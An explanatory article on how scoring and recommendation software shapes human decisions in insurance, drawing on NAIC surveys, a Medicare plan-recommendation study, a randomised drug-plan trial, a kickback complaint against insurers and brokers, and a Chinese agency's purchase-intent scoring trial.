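# Algorithmic decision support in insurance when a person makes the final decision

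## How software enters an insurance decision and what the human decides

Algorithmic decision support in insurance is software that gives a score, a ranking, an estimate or a recommendation to a person who then decides. That person may be an agent selling a policy, an underwriter judging an applicant, an adjuster settling a claim or a doctor reviewing a request for treatment. When a person makes the final decision, no outcome takes effect until a named person has chosen or approved it. This protects against the software's mistakes only if the person changes some outcomes and those changes are, on balance, improvements.

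### From the sale to the claim

A driver might buy car insurance through an agent, who advises customers on policies and sells them. The agent enters the driver's car, address and budget into software, which returns a ranked list of policies. The agent then chooses which of them to recommend to the driver, who decides which to buy.

The application then goes to the insurer, where software places the driver in a risk class, a group of customers with similar expected claims and prices. An underwriter is the employee who decides whether to accept a risk, on what terms and at what price. The underwriter can accept the software's class, ask for more information or change the terms. Some applications may never reach an underwriter. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) reviews four surveys by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC),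 the US insurance regulators' association, and reports that car insurers use, or plan to use, artificial intelligence (AI) to determine rating classes and to automate approvals and denials.

Eight months later the driver has a collision and sends in photographs of the damage. Software can assess the damage from the images, choose which adjuster receives the claim, score it for possible fraud and suggest a payment, all of which Cole and colleagues list among insurers' present or planned uses. The claims adjuster investigates, then decides or negotiates what the insurer pays. If the fraud score is high, the claim may go to the special investigation unit, the insurer's team for suspected fraud, where an investigator decides whether to pursue it. An honest claim that the software marks as suspect is a false positive. Some insurers use a low score to speed up payment.

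Health insurance also involves prior authorization, in which the insurer must agree to cover a service before the patient receives it. Software can pull facts from the medical record and compare them with the coverage rules. A reviewer then approves the request or issues an adverse determination, which is a decision to deny, reduce or delay coverage.

Software shapes the file each of these people receives, and so narrows their decision before they make it. The adjuster works on a claim that software assigned to her, perhaps with a damage estimate already attached, and the investigator sees mostly claims that scored high.

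### Automation, automatic approval and advice

The NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* (May 2025) distinguishes three roles for a model. In automation, no human intervenes. In augmentation, the model suggests an answer to the person who decides. In support, it supplies information without suggesting a decision.

Under full automation, the software's output is the decision. The insurer issues or refuses the policy before any employee has read the application. A person may review the decision later, but only if the customer complains.

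Many insurers prefer to automate only approvals. Software approves the cases that clearly meet the rules and passes the rest to a person. One health insurer told the NAIC that it had intended its model to approve requests automatically or send them for normal human review, not to deny them. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, favour this arrangement for simple requests. They reason that insurers approve most prior authorization requests anyway, so reviewers could spend their time on the complicated ones. The arrangement also suits the many health plans that must by law have a medical professional review every denial.

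Automating only approvals ensures that a person reads every case before it is refused. However, a mistaken approval stands unless someone audits it. The reviewer also knows that the software did not approve any of the cases she receives, which may influence how she reads them.

When the software only recommends, a person must act before anything happens. She has the most formal power in this arrangement, but her actual influence is hard to see from outside because the record of an approved recommendation looks the same whether she studied the file for an hour or clicked after five seconds.

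Health insurers report little full automation. Of 84 responses to the NAIC on this point, 54 put the share of fully automated algorithms at zero, 21 put it at 5% and two put it at 75%. These answers are weak evidence of how many decisions are automated, because NAIC staff asked for shares of algorithms, and one automatic algorithm can process more cases than twenty advisory ones. Fourteen respondents put everything under "other". One insurer called the question "a very poorly worded inquiry" and asked whether to count decisions or weigh their impact.

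Practice varies in other lines of business. NAIC staff found in 2023 that most of the models that home insurers use to refer claims for fraud investigation augment a human decision. Some life insurers fully automate tasks, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *58% of life insurers use artificial intelligence or are interested*.

### How many insurers use these systems

Published adoption figures often mix systems in use with plans and experiments. The NAIC health survey allows a separation. Its 93 respondents were mostly large insurers doing business in 16 states, and they answered between late 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 78 (84%) already used AI somewhere in their operations. Another three planned to, five were exploring it and seven had no plans. By function, the picture is more modest:

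| Function at 93 health insurers | In production | Planned within a year | Planned later | No use or plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and marketing | 37 | 12 | 4 | 40 |
| Pricing and plan design | 22 | 15 | 22 | 34 |
| Prior authorization | 18 | 16 | 28 | 31 |
| Claims adjudication | 31 | 10 | 9 | 43 |
| Fraud detection | 42 | 10 | 8 | 33 |

The fraud figures may be unreliable because they are identical to the survey's figures for utilization management (checks on whether care is necessary), possibly because of a copying error.

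Readers can easily overstate current use from such a table. Mello and colleagues report that 37% of large health insurers use AI for prior authorization, which matches the combined share of the 18 insurers with systems in production and the 16 that planned to have them within a year. The 18 with systems in production make up 19%.

Of the 76 insurers that sell individual health policies, 29 told the NAIC that they had AI in production to review prior authorizations for approval, and four said they had it to review them for denial. This gap is consistent with the preference for automating approvals. But 29 insurers in one market cannot be a subset of the 18 in the table, so respondents probably read the two questions differently, and both counts should be treated as approximate.

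For the other lines, Cole and colleagues report that 88% of car insurers (surveyed in 2021), 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers (both surveyed in 2023) were using, planning to use or exploring AI. The comparable figure for health insurers is 92% (86 of the 93). Current use of particular tools is lower. Nearly half of the car insurers were already using AI to inform adjusters, the most common use in claims. Nearly 23% of home insurers were using it in subrogation, the recovery of a claim's cost from whoever caused the loss.

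The newest of these answers date from January 2025, so present use is probably higher. The surveys also miss a good deal of decision support. For the health survey, the NAIC excluded scorecards that use fixed rules to turn a customer's characteristics into a decision, though these can influence an underwriter as much as a machine learning system can.

### How an output steers a decision

A default is the outcome that stands unless someone changes it. Suppose an adjuster opens the driver's claim and finds $4,200 already in the payment field. She can accept that figure with one click, but to pay $5,000 she has to type a new number and perhaps write a justification. She is free to do either, but changing the figure takes longer, and she has forty other claims open.

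Ranking policies affects which ones an agent discusses with a customer. If the agent's screen ranks thirty policies and the agent has time to discuss only the first three, the customer never hears about the twelfth, even though it is available and the agent has not rejected any recommendation. Whoever chose the ranking formula, which might weigh the customer's likely costs or the agent's commission, has therefore influenced the sale.

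A threshold determines which scores lead to action. If 10,000 claims have fraud scores from 0 to 100, with 600 scoring at least 60 and 150 scoring at least 80, a manager who sets the referral threshold at 80 instead of 60 keeps 450 claims from reaching investigators. This is also a human decision, but the manager makes it once for all claims, without looking at any of them. Investigators can clear the claims they receive, but they have no occasion to correct the scores of claims that are never referred to them.

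Mello and colleagues worry that an AI tool may influence a medical reviewer even when it makes no recommendation. If it assembles the evidence and writes a summary, the summary may give the reviewer a preconceived idea of the right answer. They did not measure this effect, and they say there is still little concrete evidence on how well these tools work. They propose requiring insurers to attest that a medical professional assesses every complex request without an AI-written summary or an AI recommendation to deny. On their view, tools in the NAIC's "support" category could influence decisions more than the name suggests.

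### Overrides, automation bias and a test of the human decision

An override is a final decision that differs from the software's recommendation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Automation bias would produce a low override rate, but so would excellent software with an attentive reviewer, who would find little to correct.

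Pressure from an employer can also lead a reviewer to accept a wrong recommendation. Mello and colleagues report fears that insurers push reviewers to follow AI recommendations closely to cut costs. A reviewer who gives in to this pressure may already see the error, so training her to be more sceptical of computers would not help.

One health insurer told the NAIC that its controls can include tools that monitor the timing of decisions to detect automation bias. A very short decision time would be good evidence that nobody read the file, but a reviewer who took longer might still have deferred to the software.

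A better test compares the final decisions with those the software alone would have produced. If they are all the same, the person changed nothing. Any cases that differ can then be examined to see whether the person's change improved the outcome.

Suppose that software makes 1,000 recommendations, each simply right or wrong, and 120 are wrong. A reviewer changes 60 of the 1,000. In 40 of these cases the recommendation was wrong and she repairs it; in the other 20 it was right and she spoils it. The number of errors left is

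120 − 40 + 20 = 100.

Her review has removed 20 errors. Now suppose that she had repaired 20 and spoiled 40. The result would be

120 − 20 + 40 = 140.

The override rate is 6% in both cases, but the review is useful in the first and harmful in the second, where it leaves 140 errors. Approving all 1,000 recommendations unread would have left 120.

A reviewer's value also depends on how accurate the software is. In the favourable case, she corrected a third of the wrong recommendations (40 of 120) and wrongly overrode about 2.3% of the right ones (20 of 880). If better software made only 20 errors in 1,000 cases and both rates stayed the same, she would correct 6.7 errors and introduce 22.3 on average, raising the total from 20 to about 36. Errors would rise because she would have fewer wrong recommendations to correct and more right ones to override. In practice, her rates might change as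 the software improved, so an insurer would have to measure them again after each major update.

An error count gives every error equal weight, but errors rarely do equal harm. If the 40 errors the reviewer corrected were small overpayments and the 20 she introduced were refusals of necessary treatment, she may have done more harm than good, even though she reduced the total to 100. Her changes did net harm if the average error she introduced was more than twice as harmful as the average error she corrected.

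US regulators are starting to take an interest in override figures. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes a draft guide for the state officials who examine insurers. Under the draft, examiners would consider whether a reviewer has real authority to reverse a decision and is qualified to evaluate the tool, and whether measures such as override and escalation rates show that the review process works. An override rate of zero over thousands of cases would be a fair reason for suspicion, but an examiner could not tell from a rate of 6% whether the errors had fallen to 100 or risen to 140.

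Comparing outcomes is difficult in practice. The insurer must keep a record of each recommendation as it stood before the person acted, and someone must know the right answer, which often nobody does. A rejected applicant never files the claims that would show whether the rejection was sound, and a fraudulent claim paid without investigation looks like an honest one. Equally qualified people also disagree about the same file, so a second opinion does not always settle which decision was correct.

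Researchers often compare how people perform with and without the software. Such a study can show that agents or adjusters do better work with the tool, but it can't show whether the tool would do even better without them. To find that out, researchers also need results from the software alone.

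## Medicare agents who were given plan recommendations

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Members can get their coverage from the original program or from a Medicare Advantage plan run by a private insurer. These plans differ in premiums, what patients pay towards each visit or prescription, and which doctors they cover.

In *Managing Intelligence*, Gruber, Handel and colleagues (2020) studied about 800 agents who helped people choose among these plans on a large private exchange, a marketplace through which employers offer coverage to their retirees. Customers had about 12 plans to choose from on average, and calls took nearly an hour in 2015. By 2017 the exchange was using a recommendation tool from Picwell, a technology company, in every sale. Agents still decided what to advise, and customers made the final choice.

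### From a list of prescriptions to a score

The agent entered the customer's age, sex, location and regular prescriptions. A machine learning model, built on the claims of about 1.2 million Medicare Advantage members, then matched the customer to a group of people with similar expected medical spending.

Next, the software applied each plan's rules to the actual claims of everyone in that group. This gave a range of out-of-pocket costs for each plan, meaning what the patient pays beyond the premium. The agent saw this range and a single figure for the plan's expected total cost:

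expected total cost = annual premium + average out-of-pocket cost.

Finally, the software added a penalty for risk, equal to the extra premium a cautious person would pay to be certain of her costs. It converted the result into a score out of 100, with the best plan for that customer at the top. Plans scoring 90 or more appeared in green, those from 75 to 89 in yellow and the rest in red. The exchange told agents to treat any green plan as a good match. Picwell usually asks customers how they feel about risk but could not do so here, so the software treated everyone as equally cautious.

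The score left out doctor networks, so a plan could rank first even if it did not cover the customer's cardiologist. The score also left out the insurer's brand, how the insurer organised care, and anything about the customer's health that was not evident from the customer's prescriptions, such as a planned operation.

The cost predictions were rough, explaining only 6.9% of the variation in people's medical spending, excluding drugs. But medical spending is very hard to predict for any one person, and the government's own model for new Medicare members explained only 1.9%.

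### A comparison between two years

Agents could use Picwell in 2015, but it had arrived only weeks before the annual enrollment season and they had to leave their usual software to open it. Few used it consistently. For the 2017 season, the exchange built it into the enrollment software, trained the agents and required them to request recommendations for every customer. Gruber and colleagues compare 31,090 enrollments from 2015 with 27,739 from 2017, leaving out 2016 because too few customers joined that year.

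The exchange assigned customers to agents at random, so no agent had systematically harder cases. If one agent's customers ended up in worse plans than another's, the agent was probably the reason. However, the exchange did not randomise access to the tool, and no group of agents worked without it in 2017, so the estimate of its effect depends on comparing the two years.

The plans on offer had changed in the meantime. To allow for this, Gruber and colleagues built a model in which each plan has a value to the customer:

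value = premium × its weight + expected out-of-pocket cost × its weight + network breadth × its weight + brand + other features + chance.

The higher a plan's value compared with the others, the more likely the customer is to choose it. The researchers estimated the weights separately for each year. They then applied the 2015 weights to the plans offered in 2017 to predict what people would have bought if they and their agents had kept choosing as they had in 2015.

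This accounts for the change in plans but not the other changes. Only 305 agents worked in both seasons, and more than half of the 2017 agents had never sold Medicare plans on the exchange. The 2017 agents also had new training. It therefore seems best to treat the estimate as the combined effect of the tool, the requirement to use it and the training. A general shift towards more suitable plans looks less likely as an explanation, because *Managing Intelligence* (2021), a revised draft by Gruber, Handel and colleagues, reports that market shares in the same areas showed no such shift over the period.

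### Cheaper plans and shorter calls

In 2015 the average customer enrolled in a plan with an expected total cost $1,261 a year above that of the cheapest plan available to her. By 2017 this gap had fallen to $895. Some of the fall came from the change in the plans themselves, since the model predicts a gap of $1,173 if people had faced the 2017 plans with their 2015 habits. The improvement that Gruber and colleagues credit to decision support is the remainder:

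$1,173 − $895 = $278.

"Cheapest" here means cheapest by Picwell's own estimate, whether or not the plan covers the customer's doctors. This is a serious limitation, because the same predictions are used both to advise agents and to judge the plans chosen. An agent who followed the ranking would appear to improve even if the predictions were poor. If a customer expecting a hip replacement chose a plan that Picwell estimated to be expensive, her choice would count as a mistake.

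The model's weights suggest how choices changed. A negative weight means people avoided a feature, and the brand weights are relative to a regional insurer.

| Feature of the plan | Weight in 2015 | Weight in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual premium, per $100 | −0.098 | −0.063 |
| Expected out-of-pocket cost, per $100 | −0.015 | −0.072 |
| Deductible, per $100 | −0.347 | −0.043 |
| Network breadth | 0.019 | 0.030 |
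| Humana brand | 0.99 | −0.32 |
| Kaiser Permanente brand | 3.17 | 2.06 |

A dollar is worth the same to a customer whether she pays it as premium or at the pharmacy. In 2015, however, choices were 6.5 times as sensitive to premiums as to expected out-of-pocket costs. In 2017, they were nearly equally sensitive to both.

Suppose plan A has no premium and an expected out-of-pocket cost of $3,000, while plan B has a premium of $900 and an expected out-of-pocket cost of $1,400. Plan B is $700 cheaper overall. If the plans are otherwise identical, a customer has about a 34% chance of choosing plan B under the 2015 weights and about a 64% chance under the 2017 weights.

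Premiums lost much of their excess influence in every version of the analysis, but the drop in the ratio from 6.5 in 2015 to one in 2017 depends on the specification. When Gruber and colleagues exclude the 5% of customers with the largest losses, the 2015 ratio is only about 2.3. In a simpler version of the model, without deductibles or risk, the 2017 ratio is still about 3.5.

The researchers also asked whether the 2015 agents weighed costs correctly but estimated them badly. They simulated agents who gave both costs equal weight but made large random errors in estimating out-of-pocket spending. Even with typical errors of $3,000, the ratio stayed below two. Bad estimates alone therefore poorly explain a ratio of 6.5, though they could account for much of a ratio of 2.3.

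Average call time fell 21%, from 53 to 42 minutes, and calls became shorter for both weak and strong agents. Shorter calls matter to the exchange because agents' time on calls is most of the cost of enrolling another customer. Again, the new software and training were introduced together, so the software alone may not explain the drop.

### Weak and strong agents

Gruber and colleagues ranked agents by how much more their 2015 customers' plans cost than the cheapest plan. The average difference was $893 for the best fifth of agents and $1,734 for the worst fifth. Both groups had about four years of experience and spent similar amounts of time on calls.

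In 2017 the gap between the groups nearly disappeared. Holding the available plans fixed, customers of the weakest agents gained $354 on average, while customers of the strongest agents were $55 worse off. Before the tool, the weakest agents gave premiums about 16 times as much weight as out-of-pocket costs, and the strongest gave them about twice as much. With the tool, all five groups weighted the two nearly equally.

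Some of the narrowing between agents would have happened without the recommendations. An agent can land in the bottom fifth through bad luck with a few customers, and her results will then tend to improve. Gruber and colleagues reply that if luck explained the narrowing, the best agents' results should have fallen as much as the worst agents' rose. This reply is weak, because the gains of the five groups (−$55, $118, $133, $305 and $354) are spread fairly evenly around their average of $171, and a general improvement plus ordinary luck could produce much the same pattern. The paper's other check is more convincing because it looks at agents with more than 50 customers in each year, for whom luck matters much less. The weakest of these agents still began with far more lopsided weights and still converged.

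Better individual choices may also harm the market through adverse selection, the tendency of people with higher expected claims to buy more insurance than the price assumes. In 2015 the healthiest tenth of customers were more likely than others to buy plans with high premiums, but by 2017 they were much less likely to. If healthy people leave the generous plans, insurers may have to charge more for those plans. The researchers did not estimate the size of this effect, and Medicare already adjusts its payments to insurers for members' health. They also say insurers might design plans to score well while cutting back on whatever the algorithm ignores.

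### Whether the agents overrode the tool selectively

An agent who enrolled every customer in the cheapest plan by Picwell's estimate would have had a loss of zero on this measure. The actual loss in 2017 was $895, and only 18% of customers were in the cheapest plan, so agents and customers often departed from the ranking. Gruber and colleagues argue that they did so selectively, relying on the tool for costs and overruling it when they had information it lacked.

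Part of the researchers' case rests on doctor networks. One worry about decision support is that people will neglect anything missing from the score, which here would have reduced the weight on network breadth. The researchers describe that weight as essentially unchanged, although their estimates show it rose by more than half.

The model scales each year's weights by how erratic the choices were, so weights from different years are hard to compare directly. Converting them into dollars is more useful. One point of network breadth was worth about $20 of annual premium in 2015 and $48 in 2017. Measured against expected out-of-pocket costs instead, its value fell from about $127 to $42. The value placed on networks therefore changed, but on either measure customers and agents still cared about them after the tool arrived.

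This does not show that agents were using private knowledge. The network measure records how broad a plan's network is, not whether it includes the customer's own doctors, so an agent who favoured broad networks for everyone would produce the same weight as one who asked each customer about her doctors. According to Gruber and colleagues, agents already had a separate tool for looking up doctors, so part of their apparent advantage over Picwell may have come from other software. An agent who picked a green plan that covered the customer's doctors over a slightly higher-scoring green plan was also following the exchange's instructions, so calling the choice an override overstates the agent's independence.

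Kaiser Permanente kept much of its appeal once agents had the tool, while most other large brands lost nearly all of theirs. Kaiser's plans typically had high expected costs and low Picwell scores. Kaiser runs its own network of doctors and hospitals as well as selling insurance, so choosing it means choosing a different way of receiving care.

The customers who gave up Kaiser were mainly those for whom it was most expensive. Among people who stood to lose more than $1,000 by choosing Kaiser, 61% chose it in 2015 and 25% in 2017. People who stood to lose less tended to stay. Gruber and colleagues conclude that agents weighed the customer's preference for Kaiser against its cost, and deferred to the tool when the cost was too high.

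The pattern is good evidence that agents did not follow the ranking blindly. But it would also appear if all agents had the same fixed preference for Kaiser and had become more sensitive to cost, even if they knew nothing about any particular customer.

It is also hard to credit the agents alone, because the data record the plan the customer enrolled in, not the one the agent recommended. If an agent recommended the top plan and the customer chose another to keep her Kaiser doctor, the record would look the same as an override by the agent. The study can therefore support a claim only about agents and customers together.

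How often customers switched plans the next year is a partial test of whether the departures were improvements. Of those who had enrolled in their top-scoring plan, 3.2% switched to another plan in 2018, compared with 6.8% of people in yellow plans and 8.4% of people in red ones. Gruber and colleagues take this as a sign that the plans the tool scored highest suited people better. If so, it counts against many of the overrides. Kaiser is again an exception. Its customers were less likely to switch than those of regional insurers, which suggests that choosing Kaiser against the ranking was often sensible.

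Switching is an imperfect measure of satisfaction. Most people keep a plan they dislike, and leaving Kaiser usually means changing doctors. Customers who returned to the exchange may also have spoken to an agent who had the same tool and would suggest leaving a red plan.

Gruber and colleagues use the random assignment of customers to agents to try to isolate the effect of the score. Some agents tended to enroll people in higher-scoring plans, so some customers got better scores by chance. They report that three extra points, a typical difference between agents, made customers 7 percentage points less likely to switch. This seems doubtful because so few customers switched at all. The same regression also contains estimates as large as 0.84, for customers of the insurer Aetna, which is implausible as a change in probability. The figures look more like coefficients from a model on another scale.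 If so, three extra points would lower a 5% switching rate by less than one percentage point.

The direction of the result is still useful because agents who enrolled customers in higher-scoring plans in 2017 had not done unusually well on costs in 2015, so they do not appear to have already been better agents.

The evidence suggests that agents and customers overrode the tool selectively. They kept paying attention to things the tool left out, and the Kaiser choices look reasonable. We don't know whether departing from the recommendations was an improvement on balance, because nobody measured what customers gained in return for the $895.

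### The researchers' stake in Picwell

All four researchers owned part of Picwell, which supplied the data, and one of them, Samuel Kina, worked there. They disclose this in both drafts. People with a financial interest in the product therefore chose the model, the sample and the measure of success. Several of the headline figures are sensitive to those choices, though the financial interest does not show that the results are wrong.

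The study appears to have remained a working paper, which the National Bureau of Economic Research circulates without peer review. The 2021 draft repeats the main figures. A later article in the journal Management Science, *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, still cites the 2020 version.

### Customers who received the advice directly

In *How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019) tested a similar kind of tool in a randomised trial, which avoids the problem with Gruber and colleagues' before-and-after comparison. The participants were older patients of a large medical group in California who were choosing for themselves from the 22 Medicare Part D prescription drug plans on offer for 2017.

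The researchers randomly divided 1,185 volunteers into three groups. One group received links to public resources. Another used an online tool that showed each plan's government star rating for quality and its estimated cost based on the patient's prescriptions. The third used the same tool with an "expert" score that combined cost and stars, and the top three plans marked as recommended. Both versions of the tool listed the plans in the same order, so any difference between the two groups' results came from the scores and labels.

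In the group given only links, 28% changed plans. Offering the tool with scores raised this by eight percentage points, while offering it without scores raised it by about one point, which could easily be due to chance. Patients offered the scores also chose plans that cut their expected annual costs by $94 more than the plans chosen by the links-only group. The evidence for a difference between the two versions of the tool is weaker, and the increase in people choosing one of the three recommended plans could not be distinguished from zero.

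The trial provides some evidence that a score affects choices in ways that the information behind it does not. The score added no new facts about the plans, but Bundorf and colleagues estimate that patients who saw it cared less about insurers' brands and valued an extra quality star at hundreds of dollars less than patients who saw only the information. They suggest that an algorithm can change people's ideas of what they should want.

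This makes the fall in brand weights on the exchange harder to interpret. Agents may have learned that different insurers' plans were much alike, as Gruber and colleagues believe, or they may have adopted the score's criteria, which did not include brand.

Agents with Picwell finished their calls sooner, but patients offered the expert scores were more likely to spend over an hour on their choice (eight percentage points above the 75% in the group with links). These patients were also more satisfied with the process. More time may be a good sign for someone who would otherwise have renewed her plan without looking at alternatives.

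Agents may help most by getting advice to people who would never look for it. Bundorf and colleagues invited 29,451 patients to their trial, and about 4% joined. Those whose choices the tool would probably have changed most were the least likely to sign up. On the exchange, agents had to run the tool for everyone. But the trial had no group that received the scores through an agent, so it can't show how much an agent adds.

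The trial's participants were also unusual, since most of the 928 people who completed it lived in the heart of Silicon Valley, according to SIEPR's *Can machine based advice help you make better financial decisions*, a policy brief from Stanford. But the trial has a stronger publication record than the Picwell study. The researchers registered their design in advance, and the work appeared in Management Science as Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale's *How Do Consumers Interact with Digital Expert Advice?* (2024).

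### When an agent's pay depends on the plan

The agents on the exchange earned an hourly wage and a bonus for each enrollment. The bonus was the same for every Medicare Advantage plan, so an agent had no financial reason to prefer one insurer's plan to another's. Gruber and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement is unusual and expect advice elsewhere to be worse.

On May 1, 2025, the US government filed a complaint against three insurers (Aetna, Elevance Health and Humana) and three large brokers (eHealth, GoHealth and SelectQuote). The Justice Department alleges in its summary, *The United States Files False Claims Act Complaint*, that from 2016 to at least 2021 the insurers paid the brokers hundreds of millions of dollars in illegal kickbacks for enrolling people in their Medicare Advantage plans. It also alleges that the brokers directed customers to the insurers that paid most,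 whether or not the plans suited the customers.

The department also alleges that brokers set up teams of agents who could sell only the plans of insurers that paid the brokers, and at times refused to sell the plans of insurers that did not pay enough. It says that Aetna and Humana threatened to withhold payments to reduce the number of disabled people brokers enrolled, and that the brokers or their agents turned away or redirected disabled customers. Incentives can therefore affect which customers an agent pursues as well as what she recommends. Sales scores can do the same, like those given to Chinese agents that predicted which customers would buy.

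The case began as a whistleblower's lawsuit. The whistleblower's *US ex rel Shea Amended Complaint* (2025) also names WellCare, an insurer that the government's complaint does not name.

All six companies the government sued reject the accusations. ProgramBusiness' *Justice Department Files Complaint Against Major Medicare Insurers Over Broker Payments* reports that Humana and CVS Health, Aetna's parent, disagreed with the claims and intended to defend themselves, while Elevance was confident that its payments complied with federal rules. eHealth called the claims meritless, SelectQuote called them baseless, and GoHealth denied wrongdoing and said the allegations included misrepresentations. No court had ruled on their liability when the government filed its complaint.

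The department's announcement does not mention recommendation software, but the conduct it alleges would limit what such software could achieve. An agent on a team that can sell only one insurer's plans can't act on a ranking that puts another insurer first. An agent with a wider choice could still override good advice because a different plan paid her more. About a third of people in Medicare seek help choosing between the original program and a private plan, according to KFF Health News' *Trump’s DOJ Accuses Medicare Advantage Insurers of Paying ‘Kickbacks’ for Primo Customers*. They would have no easy way to tell whether an agent overrode a recommendation for higher pay or to let them keep their doctor.

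## Chinese agents who were told which customers would buy

In 2021 a large independent insurance agency in China tried software that ranked customers for its agents by how likely each was to buy. The agents earned commission, a percentage of the premium on every policy they sold. The agency designed the trial and later gave anonymised data to Xing Liu, a finance researcher at Tsinghua University. In *Artificial Intelligence and Customer Acquisition in Retail Financial Services* (2024), Liu reports that agents with the software sold more, and finds signs that they paid less attention to which customers were likely to claim.

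### From clicks on WeChat to a score

The agency's agents advertise on WeChat, China's largest social network. An agent posts a product brochure, or an article about the warning signs of heart disease, and gets a notification whenever somebody opens it. The notification gives the title and the reading time. A busy agent gets many of these notifications, some from people who tapped by accident.

The agency's model used more than 1,000 features of each visitor's reading history to estimate the probability that the visitor would buy. It did not predict which product the visitor would buy. The app then showed the agent a tag marking the visitor's intent to buy as high, middle or low, and a percentage showing how much the visitor's underlying score had changed from one seven-day period to the next.

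Visitors whose scores had risen appeared on an "Active" list, with the largest rise at the top. Those whose scores had fallen went on a "Silent" list. A visitor whose score jumped from a low base could therefore appear above someone whose interest had been high for weeks.

Agents without the score still received every notification, and their app listed visitors by most recent visit. The model used no information that these agents lacked, and an agent with enough patience could in principle have done the same processing herself. Any difference in sales between the groups should therefore come from the processing rather than from access to the reading records.

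The trial ran from 9 August to 16 November 2021. Agents whose account number ended in an even digit got the score when they first opened the relevant page. Liu's main sample has 5,430 agents with the score and 5,695 without, all of whom opened the page early enough to leave at least four weeks of results. Before the trial these agents had sold about twice as much as the agency's other agents, so the results may not apply to less active ones.

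### More sales and more commission

Both sales and earnings rose. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each gain.

| Average per agent | Without the score | Gain with the score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies sold | 2.94 | 0.31 (11%) | 0.05 to 0.57 |
| Premiums, in yuan | 1,965 | 276 (14%) | 33 to 518 |
| Commission, in yuan | 579 | 91 (16%) | 16 to 167 |

Premiums rose by about $41 per agent, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. More than half of the agents in each group sold nothing during the trial. The figures exclude sales to customers who had never clicked on an advertisement. If agents neglected those customers to pursue the ones with high scores, their total sales rose by less than 14%.

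Liu attributes the gain to agents concentrating on the customers most likely to buy. On the Active list, visitors with a high tag were more likely to buy than visitors with a low tag, by 1.6 percentage points when agents could not see the tags and by 2.9 points when they could.

However, the same estimates imply that the gap widened because low-intent visitors bought less. When the agent had the score, the chance of buying was 1.7 percentage points lower for low-intent visitors and 0.4 points lower for high-intent visitors. The extra sales therefore probably came from reaching more people rather than from persuading a larger share of the promising ones. Agents with the score had a larger share of first-time visitors, and most of their extra policies went to new clients.

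The app's click records show attention more directly, though only for agents who had the score. On an average day, these agents opened the profiles of 3.1% of the visitors on the Active list and 0.16% of those on the Silent list. Among Active visitors, they were 3.2 percentage points more likely to open the profile of someone with a high tag than someone with a low one. High scorers were also listed near the top of the screen, which may explain some of the difference, but Liu finds the same pattern after allowing for position.

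Splitting visitors into Active and Silent lists may have mattered as much as the tags. Agents could look at either list at any time, but they opened Silent profiles about a twentieth as often as Active ones. The tags had no detectable effect on sales to Silent visitors.

Weaker agents changed their behaviour most, as on the Medicare exchange. The link between tags and sales strengthened more among agents without a degree, those with less than 11 months at the agency and those outside the top quarter for past sales. Liu's explanation is that these agents had been worse at reading the raw notifications.

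The score also affected which products agents sold to whom. High-intent visitors were 0.6 points more likely than low-intent visitors to buy a policy with an above-average commission rate when agents did not have the score, and 1.7 points more likely when they did. The average commission rate did not change, so agents seem to have directed higher-commission products to high-intent visitors.

Liu looked for harm to customers and found that cancellations did not increase and that agents sold a wider variety of products. This is somewhat reassuring, but a customer with an unsuitable policy may not discover the problem until she makes a claim.

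### How adverse selection costs an insurer money

Insurance agents sell policies, but they also ask customers about their health and help them complete the declaration that the insurer uses to accept or refuse the application. An agent can turn away someone who seems a bad risk. The insurer makes the final underwriting decision, but relies heavily on what the agent has found out.

If she asks fewer questions, the insurer is more exposed to adverse selection, in which riskier people buy more cover. Suppose 100 people each buy one unit of health cover. Eighty of them have expected claims of 100 yuan per unit and 20 have expected claims of 600 yuan, but the insurer can't tell them apart. The average expected claim is

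(80 × 100 + 20 × 600) ÷ 100 = 200 yuan,

so a premium of 200 yuan per unit covers the claims. Now suppose that the 20 high-risk people know they are ill and buy two units each. The insurer collects 120 × 200 = 24,000 yuan and expects to pay

80 × 100 + 40 × 600 = 32,000 yuan.

The insurer loses 8,000 yuan. To break even, it would have to charge about 267 yuan per unit. Some of the healthy people would then leave, since their expected claims are only 100 yuan, and the break-even price would rise again. If an agent finds out which applicants are ill, the insurer can charge them more, exclude their condition or refuse them.

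### What the claims showed

In the example, people with more cover also claim more per unit. Liu tests for a link between cover and claims among the policies sold during the trial:

log of amount claimed = b × log of amount insured + controls.

The controls are facts the insurer already knows, such as the customer's age, sex and province, the type of product and the premium per yuan of cover. A positive b means that customers with larger policies claimed more than the controls predict. The table gives b for each group, with standard errors in brackets.

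| Controls | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and product | 0.000 (0.047) | 0.154 (0.056) |
| Also the insurer | −0.023 (0.066) | 0.292 (0.115) |
| Also the insurer and the agent | 0.002 (0.112) | 0.427 (0.160) |

Policies sold by agents without the score show no sign of adverse selection. Among policies sold by agents with the score, 10% more cover was associated with roughly 1.5% to 4% more in claims. With the fullest controls, the difference between the groups is 0.43, but the uncertainty is large, with a 95% margin of about 0.38 either way.

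These figures are based on few claims. Liu collected the data on 6 June 2022, less than ten months after the trial began, and had claims data only for certain student safety, accident and health policies. Earlier claims on these agents' policies averaged about 1,400 yuan. If the new claims were similar in size, the averages in the paper imply that only 200 to 250 of about 6,000 policies had a claim.

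A second analysis puts all the policies in one model and separates customers by tag. Liu highlights coefficients of 0.221 for high-intent customers and 0.235 for middle-intent ones, and reads them as showing much worse adverse selection than among the same kinds of customer in the other group. This reading seems mistaken. In a model of this form, the coefficients measure how much more the score changed b for these customers than for low-intent customers, and b fell by 0.184 for low-intent customers. The direct comparison between agents with and without the score is therefore

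0.221 − 0.184 = 0.037 for high-intent customers, and
0.235 − 0.184 = 0.051 for middle-intent customers.

With the fullest controls, these figures become 0.164 and 0.007. All four are positive, but they are much smaller than one would expect from the separate estimates for the two groups. The fall for low-intent customers is also uncertain, because agents with the score sold them only about 200 of these policies.

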